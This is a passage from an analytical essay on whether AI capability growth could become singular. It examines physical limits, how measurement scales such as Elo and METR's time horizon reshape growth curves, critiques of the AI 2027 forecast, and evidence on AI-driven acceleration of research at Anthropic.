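The ceiling for algorithms is the least certain. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, judged that 10^15 operations a second were probably enough to match the human brain. A brain running at that rate for thirty years would perform about 10^24 operations, while xAI used 3.5 × 10^26 to train Grok 3. Software that learned as efficiently as a person would need about 350 times less compute than Grok 3 did. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain runs from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, so the factor could be anywhere from 35,000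 down to 3.5. The comparison also ignores what evolution built into the brain before birth. On the other hand, the brain shows only that this efficiency is possible, and more efficient algorithms may exist.

Training data may run out sooner. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta had trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 15 trillion, a twentieth of that. AI systems can produce more text, but this synthetic text may be less useful, so Jafari and colleagues count each synthetic token as a fraction of a real one. If the fraction were a tenth, doubling the stock would take 3,000 trillion synthetic tokens.

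Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the standard transistor technology used in chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as it was then. Electricity supply also limits growth. A very large AI data centre draws about one gigawatt, and the world generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average. New power stations could raise that limit considerably, since the sunlight striking the Earth carries about 50,000 times as much power as the world's electricity supply.

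The most fundamental of these limits is Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for a 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at the limit. If each operation has to erase a few hundred bits, chips could become about a million times as efficient as the H100. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle be even more efficient.

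| Limit | Approximate room above recent levels | What could raise the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human text for training | 20 times | Synthetic data |
| Standard chip technology | 200 times | A different kind of chip |
| Algorithms | 350 times or more, very uncertain | Unknown |
| Present electricity supply | 3,500 times one large data centre | New power stations |
| Landauer's principle | About a million times | Computing without erasure |

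The chip and electricity factors together allow about 700,000 times the computing power of one large data centre, or just over 19 doublings. Computing power that doubled every year would reach that limit in about 19 years, and Solomonoff's accelerating series would reach it in less than four. But no company could claim the world's entire electricity supply, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. Construction would therefore become a bottleneck long before computing power came near these ceilings.

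### What limits on power and bandwidth can prove

Jafari and colleagues ask whether such physical limits can rule out a finite-time singularity. They bound the slope of capability, I, by the product of two factors:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

The first factor, Φ(I), is how much a system at level I improves from a given amount of processing. The second factor, φ(t), is the rate at which the hardware can process information. The tightest of three limits determines this rate: electrical power (through Landauer's principle), memory speed, and the speed at which data can move in and out.

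Their theorem rules out a singularity if two conditions hold. The first is that φ adds up to a finite total over any finite period. This is plausible because no data centre has infinite power, and it holds even if the power supply grows exponentially. The second is that the integral of 1/Φ(I) up to infinity diverges, which is Osgood's criterion again. This holds if Φ grows in proportion to capability, or slightly faster, as I ln I does.

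The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on the second condition. If Φ(I) is I^2, the theorem doesn't apply. Capability that starts at 1 can then reach infinity in 1/φ units of time on constant power, and halving the power only doubles that time. A limit on power limits hardware, but whether it also limits capability depends on how much more a better system can achieve with the same hardware. People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it already disagree about this, and measurements of power and bandwidth cannot settle it.

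Jafari and colleagues say that in some cases physical limits "alone guarantee no runaway", but their theorem always needs the condition on Φ as well. They also define a constant as the largest gain in capability from processing one bit, but they multiply it by Φ(I), so the gain per bit can rise with capability. If the gain per bit had a fixed maximum, constant power would allow only linear growth, and the theorem would be unnecessary. As with the feedback exponent, companies' records cover too narrow a range to confirm the condition on Φ.

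Their scale for capability is a separate problem because it imposes a ceiling before any physical limit applies. It measures, in logarithms, how far a system's errors on a set of benchmarks have fallen towards the lowest possible level. If errors start at twice that level, the score can rise by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. No system could reach infinity on this scale, however much power it had.

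## Measured curves of AI capability, and how the scale changes their shape

Whether AI seems to improve steadily, exponentially or faster depends partly on the scale researchers use to measure its abilities. Jafari and colleagues' scale flattens the curve by definition, but other scales change its shape less obviously. Chess is the best-documented example, because people have rated chess programs for decades.

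### One chess program, three curves

The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64 per cent, if a draw counts as half a win. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 1.8. Suppose that a program gains 50 points a year on an opponent who never improves:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score (per cent) |
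|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64 |
| 4 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76 |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91 |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99 |

The three columns describe the same program, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score flattens out below 100 per cent.

In his second post on the CITP blog, Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. The ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Multiplying a machine's intelligence would then only add to its design skill, so its intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence. Over a time T, intelligence would grow roughly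 as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. He thought this very plausible for machine design, though he accepted that nobody could know, and he put the burden of proof on people who expect an explosion.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers it unclear whether progress in chess is better described as linear or exponential, because Elo is the logarithm of playing strength.

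This weakens Felten's example but doesn't reverse it. Suppose that progress in machine design depends on strength, not on the rating. Doubling a program's strength, and so its odds of winning, takes about 120 Elo points. If doubling a machine's intelligence adds 120 points to its skill as a designer, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If it adds only 60 points, the rate is proportional to the square root of intelligence, and growth is quadratic. Changing the scale therefore replaces Felten's logarithm with a power law, but growth is faster than exponential only if each doubling of intelligence adds more than 120 points.

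Felten's curve also changes shape with the scale. If the intelligence in his equation is a rating like Elo, the rating grows like T log T, barely faster than linearly, while strength grows like e^(T log T), or T^T, which is super-exponential and roughly factorial.

### What a logarithm cannot remove

Ord found that changing the scale can make super-exponential growth appear or disappear, but that singular growth is much harder to remove. The table shows the effect of replacing a quantity with its logarithm.

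| Growth of the quantity | Growth of its logarithm | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Straight line | On neither scale |
| Factorial | Slightly faster than a straight line | On neither scale |
| Double exponential | Exponential | On neither scale |
| Hyperbolic | Slow at first, then infinite at the same date | On both scales |

The last row holds because if a quantity grows without limit as it nears a certain date, so does its logarithm, and both become infinite at the same moment. Before then, the logarithm can be much smaller. For example, a hyperbola that starts at 1 and reaches infinity after one year equals a million when a millionth of a year remains, but its natural logarithm is then only 13.8.

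Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. A singularity on one measure is then a singularity on every similar measure, at the same date. Researchers can therefore use either Elo or playing strength to determine whether growth is singular. Felten's curve stays finite on both.

This result is less useful in practice than it sounds, because it concerns what happens as capability goes to infinity, and measurements cover only a limited range. People look for an upward bend in a chart, and a change of scale can create or remove one.

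### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs before it goes wrong. Suppose an AI system makes 10 mistakes per 100 hours of work, and its developers remove one of them every month.

| Month | Mistakes per 100 hours | Mean time between failures (hours) |
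|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 50 |
| 9 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | Infinite |

The number of mistakes falls in a straight line and reaches zero in month ten, so the mean time between failures follows a hyperbola with a singularity in that month. Perfect reliability may be hard to achieve, but it is not paradoxical. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls the singularity in month ten a coordinate singularity, meaning one that comes from the choice of measure. The first mathematical description of a black hole's edge also had a singularity of this kind, though physicists took decades to establish that.

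Ord thinks that METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning from experience or at original work, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power. The horizon also doesn't measure speed, so an infinite one would not necessarily shorten the time from one AI system to the next.

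The comparison is only approximate. If models made mistakes at a constant rate, the horizon at a success rate of 50 per cent would be 3.1 times as long as the horizon at 80 per cent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a ratio of between 4 and 6. A model can complete some long tasks every time and others never, so its chance of failure does not depend only on a task's length. A longer horizon therefore reflects both fewer mistakes and new abilities.

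### METR's time horizon

METR pays skilled programmers to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. AI models then attempt each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Later values are much longer:

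| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |

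The first three rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. The last three come from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recorded it in October. These three include a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, so the two halves of the table are not quite comparable.

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. The next table gives it in days for the original tasks and for the larger set.

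| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Larger set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Both columns get shorter towards the present, as they would on a line that bends upward. The difference between the columns is also a warning, because changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. (The top row barely changes partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and reused their old scores.)

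The choice of doubling time greatly affects forecasts. Kwa and colleagues count 167 hours as a month of human work. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, models would reach a one-month horizon in January 2027 with the 89-day doubling time, or in February 2028 with the 197-day doubling time.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50 per cent, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. Its larger set has few tasks that the latest models fail, and none longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, its horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

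METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how heavily time horizon estimates depend on modelling choices. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved. The easy failures had flattened the fitted curve, which moved the point of 50 per cent success out to longer tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to about 7 hours. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably inflate the horizon as well. They might justify a cut of 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out anything from no cut to 60 per cent.

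In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. At the same time, it added a notice to the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses.

These problems affect the shape of the curve because they mostly inflate the newest points, where a recent acceleration would show up. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this argument about Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), concluding that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

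But they probably can't explain the whole speed-up since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. If horizons had kept doubling every 197 days, Claude Opus 4.6 would have reached about 3.4 hours a year later. Even the reduced figure of 7 hours is twice that. The correction lengthens the doubling time from about 97 days to about 122, but growth was still well above the long-run rate.

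Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon doubled, while the 80 per cent horizon rose only from 66 minutes to 70. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, noticed that the 80 per cent series had risen quickly up to o3 and then returned to roughly its earlier slope. Part of the gap in growth between the two horizons arises because METR lets the steepness of the fitted curve differ between models. When METR gave all models the same steepness, it predicted results on unseen tasks better than with any other method it tried. The ratio between the two horizons would then be constant, so one could not accelerate without the other.

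### When the yardstick stretches

Different errors in human times affect the curve differently. If every task took humans half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve. On a logarithmic plot, the line would move down by one doubling but keep its slope and any bend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times always changed by less than 10 per cent.

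An error that varies with task length can change the slope. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming tasks, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They think the SWE-bench time estimates were too low, more so for easy tasks than for hard ones, which would have made weaker models' horizons too short and later progress look faster than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's data has a similar problem, which would arise if better programmers had attempted the harder tasks.

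The time a task takes people may be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

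A model that improved steadily would cross that easy stretch quickly, so its horizon would seem to accelerate. The leading models crossed it between March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and December 2024, when o1 reached a horizon of about 40 minutes. The trend seems to have steepened at roughly the same time, so the scale may have caused some of the change. It can't explain the later rise from one hour to twelve, which lies beyond the easy stretch.

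### One exponential, two, or a continuous bend

METR fits a single exponential to its data. The exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that comparison included only models released up to March 2025. Even then there were signs of a change, since Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain.

A simple calculation shows that the newer data do little to distinguish between possible growth curves. The next table compares three curves that all pass through GPT-2 in February 2019 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The first has a constant doubling time. The second consists of two exponentials that meet at the start of 2024, and the earlier one passes through GPT-4. In the third, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

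| Curve | Date for GPT-4's horizon | Date for GPT-5's horizon | Horizon in late January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | May 2022 | April 2025 | About 200 hours |
| Two exponentials | March 2023 | July 2025 | About 740 hours |
| Continuous bend | August 2023 | September 2025 | Infinite |
| Actual release | March 2023 | August 2025 | |

The single exponential fits worst, missing GPT-4 by ten months. The joined exponentials match GPT-4 only because they were built to pass through it, so that match is not evidence for them. They and the third curve each come within about a month of GPT-5, yet the joined exponentials give a horizon of a little over four months of human work at a date when the third curve gives infinity.

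The two curves should have separated by August 2026, when the joined exponentials give a horizon of about 34 hours and the bend gives about 80. But both figures are well above METR's 16-hour limit, and the gap between them is narrower than the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder set of tests that METR has since published. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months, the same doubling time that the joined exponentials in the table require after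 2024.

The update also tested judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that a computer can check may therefore follow a different curve from progress on tasks that need judgement, and a single horizon can't represent both.

*METR Time Horizons* suggests another possible shape, in which the faster growth is temporary. The essay predicted that doublings would again take seven months by the end of 2026 or during 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Two years of faster growth would then have left horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend, without permanently changing the growth rate. The exponential progress reported in November does not show this slowdown,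 but it could still come in 2027.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on human task times. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it combines 37 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a break in the trend to April 2024. The best score then rose about 90 per cent faster, at roughly 15 points a year instead of about 8.

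The index is close to a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so equal multiples add equal amounts, as they do with Elo. A straight line on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in efficiency, and the break in 2024 looks like a change from one exponential to a faster one.

Epoch AI's scores for a few leading models could also suggest a continuous bend:

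| Model | Released | Score | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The last column rises at each step, but it depends on which models we pick, and a difference of a point or two would change it considerably. Epoch AI's fits, which use many more models, gave 15 points a year for data up to December 2025 and 14 for data from September 2024 to September 2026. If the line were still bending upward, the later fit should have been steeper. On this evidence, two joined exponentials describe the index better than a single exponential or a continuous bend.

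The index and the time horizon agree fairly well. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by about 24 points and the horizon doubled about six times, or about 4 points per doubling. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double in about 190 days, and at 15 points, in about 100. METR's own figures are 197 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. This agreement makes it less likely that the speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks. However, the two series are not fully independent, because both measure the same companies' models, and those companies may concentrate on the skills that benchmarks test.

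Claude Mythos Preview may have been the start of a second break. Todd reports outside estimates that put it on trend, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on the company's internal version of the index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the publicly available models could instead show a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of improvement before and after it. On a chart, such a step looks like acceleration until enough later models appear.

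### The shrinking doublings of AI 2027

The most widely discussed forecast based on a continuous bend belongs to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its timeline model extended METR's trend into the future. In the super-exponential version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. As with improvement cycles that shorten by 10 per cent each time, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. In the notation of the power law, this is a hyperbola with a feedback exponent of about 1.15. Here is the path from a one-hour horizon if the first doubling takes four months:

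| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Length of the next doubling | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 months | 1 hour |
| 7 | 21 | 8 weeks | 128 hours |
| 11 | 27 | 5 weeks | About one working year |
| 20 | 35 | 15 days | About 500 working years |
| 40 | 39.4 | Less than 2 days | About 550 million working years |
| All | 40 | None | Infinite |

The assumption that doubling times shrink largely determines the result, regardless of the data on current models. Suppose today's horizon were one second instead of one hour, a 3,600-fold difference. The horizon would still become infinite after 40 months, and it would reach one working year after 36 months instead of 27. With constant four-month doublings, the same change would delay that milestone from 44 months to 91.

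One argument for the assumption starts from Kwa and colleagues' observation that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon, because it could complete tasks of any length. If such a system arrives at a finite date, the horizon must at some point outgrow every exponential. But this does not imply that every doubling time will be 10 per cent shorter than the last, starting now, because the horizon could grow exponentially for years and become faster than exponential only shortly before that date.

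Todd describes a more specific argument, which he says many people accept. Work that takes several weeks requires planning and the ability to notice and correct mistakes. A system that has learned these skills should be able to apply them to work that takes several months, so later doublings should be easier than earlier ones. A reader of Todd's essay replied that people don't develop this way. A junior programmer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks can't necessarily direct a multi-year project of a million lines of code, because the longer project requires new skills as well as more persistence.

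The main published criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist. It argues that the case for the super-exponential curve is conceptually weak, that the forecasters' "exponential" alternative is not a real exponential because the model also speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research, and that the curves match past data poorly. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, reports that its writer had already found the super-exponential option suspicious and set its probability to roughly zero when running the forecasters' code.

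Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecast, and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that titotal had found some real mistakes and paid a $500 reward for them, but they rejected the larger conclusion. Lifland had put the probability of super-exponential growth at 45 per cent, without counting any help from AI in research, and still considered it plausible. He also defended publishing the best model available, even if flawed, because it showed where the estimates came from and gave critics something to improve. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* sided partly with the forecasters and argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

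A close match would not have settled much, since curves that diverge widely in the future can fit the same past data about equally well. This also weakens the forecast, because if the data can't distinguish a bend from two joined exponentials, the 45 per cent is a judgement about how skills carry over to longer tasks. The date for an infinite horizon is then at least as uncertain as that judgement.

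Lifland released an updated model in June 2025, which titotal thought answered some of the objections but not most. The group's later AI Futures Model ties the horizon to the computing power and software improvements that go into an AI system, not directly to the date. Each doubling can still be easier than the last, but an easier doubling can take longer if investment slows. Todd reports that, with Kokotajlo's preferred settings, the model puts takeoff about two years after AI assistance reaches the level researchers had in spring 2026.

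Data from inside AI companies offer a check that doesn't rely on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares the original *AI 2027* curve with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. However, the data cover only four months at one company, and staff may give harder work to better models, which would make the measured horizon rise more slowly than the models' ability.

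## Evidence on whether AI's own work is steepening the curve

Capability curves can steepen without any self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When the first of these models appeared in 2024, AI still gave researchers little help, so people must have caused most of the acceleration.

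The curve model holds only if the growth rate rises because AI does the research. Benchmark scores alone can't show this. AI companies have internal records that might, such as who or what did the work and how much compute it took.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined such records at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, the amount of code produced, spending on AI agents, and the company's surveys of how much AI helps. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the researchers did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

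METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute, so a much faster pace would probably require an unusually large increase in some other input.

The main public result comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a passage saying that the company made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that. If the internal index is roughly logarithmic, like the public one, a steeper line means a higher growth rate.

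METR's overall judgement, which draws on evidence it could not publish, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic uses more training compute every year, which could also explain the steeper line, but only if that compute began to grow faster. If it had tripled every year, it would have added the same number of points to a logarithmic index each year, before and after October 2025. METR had Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

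Its tentative estimate, Lorica reports, is that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If the 80 per cent refers to the extra progress, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would account for the rest of the rise to twice the earlier pace.

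Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. His reason may be a good one, but the redactions leave the claim about causes, which matters most for the curve model, with the least public support.

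The remaining evidence is mostly circumstantial. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, notes that the speed-up seems to start in October 2025, around when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks other causes were probably large at that time, so the timing is weaker evidence of AI's role than it appears.

The episode's other argument is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted this long. This argument is stronger, though the acceleration of 2024 weakens it. On the public index, the faster pace that began with reasoning models has lasted more than two years, so a breakthrough by people can evidently raise the growth rate for a long time.

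### Readings that give a smaller speed-up

Lorica reports that the 1.9 figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, although 80,000 Hours adds that almost every version came out at around two. Anthropic's speed-up falls to 1.4 when measured against other companies' models instead of only its own past ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace is a poor guide to the frontier's, because a company that is behind can catch up using methods that others have already shown to work.

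Ord arrives at about 1.4 through a different argument, which 80,000 Hours describes as the strongest pushback. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the old pace was 10 points a year, a gain of 19 points in the first year could mean that the pace had risen to 19, or that it had risen to 14 and a one-off jump had added 5. The second year would bring another 19 points in the first case but only 14 in the second.

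The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that test scores were the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic did not redact, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. This defence is fair, but it gives outsiders no new evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check part of the comparison with other companies. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but the check convinced him of it.

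Todd had already compared several explanations for the jump in scores with Mythos. One was that the model is larger. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times the size. Another was that AI had learned general skills that carry over to longer tasks. A third was a feedback loop in AI research, which he thought less plausible than the larger model, though he could not rule any of them out. A larger model brings later progress forward without raising the long-run growth rate, while a feedback loop could keep raising that rate.

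The estimated speed-up depends as much on the baseline as on the recent scores. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth rate from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal rate were a third higher, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4, even if every recent score is correct.

The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. The index has also sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects. For example, 80,000 Hours points out that mathematics scores have not been rising much faster, even though AI systems are now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

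Anthropic had an interest in the answer because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. In August, Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The company had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains.

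METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disputes part of that assessment. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

Anthropic's later estimates were lower. According to Zvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, without claiming a sustained doubling. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic has since declared in a filing for its stock market flotation that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models. The confidence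 interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the date of the crossing is weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

### Self-reports and shares of code

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not company-wide gains.

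Averages can mislead too. If nine people answer 4 and a tenth answers 84, the average is 12. An earlier survey of heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar skew, with a median gain of 2 and a mean above 3. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quotes the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that even these figures were inflated. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of another survey, citing its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

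Respondents have to imagine the same job without AI, and they may count work they would never have done without it. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see what works. But if someone who used to test one idea now tests ten, the other nine were probably less promising, so ten times the tests bring less than ten times the progress.

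A controlled experiment avoids these problems by comparing similar tasks that developers do with and without AI. METR began a new one in August 2025 but reported in February that its data had become unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. In addition, it could not reliably measure how long some developers spent on each task.

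Counts of lines of code are also weak evidence that AI's own work is steepening the curve. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. According to Benzinga, Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its products. But if AI writes 90 per cent of a program and people spend as long checking it as they used to spend writing it, no time is saved. The share also can't go above 100 per cent, so it has to level off even if a feedback loop is getting stronger.

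Anthropic's measure of research automation is closer to what the curve model requires, because it covers research and not just code. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Extrapolating this trend in a comment that Zvi quotes, Todd projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

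However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if AI does a quarter of the work, it may not produce a quarter of the progress, because it probably takes over the easiest work first. The harder work then limits the pace, as the last unautomated tasks do in economists' weak-link models.

### How a large personal gain becomes a small overall one

A company whose researchers all code several times as fast may still improve its models only a little faster than before, because the gain shrinks at each step from coding to capability. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, researchers' labour is only one of the inputs that produce better software, and better software is only one of the things that make models more capable.

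Kwa's July note for METR (2026) considers how producing more code affects a researcher's total output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and they now produce eight times as much code of the same quality. If coding and other work combine as in the Cobb-Douglas formula (where the elasticity of substitution is 1), each researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This assumes that AI helps only with code. Other standard formulas also give a factor of more than 2.

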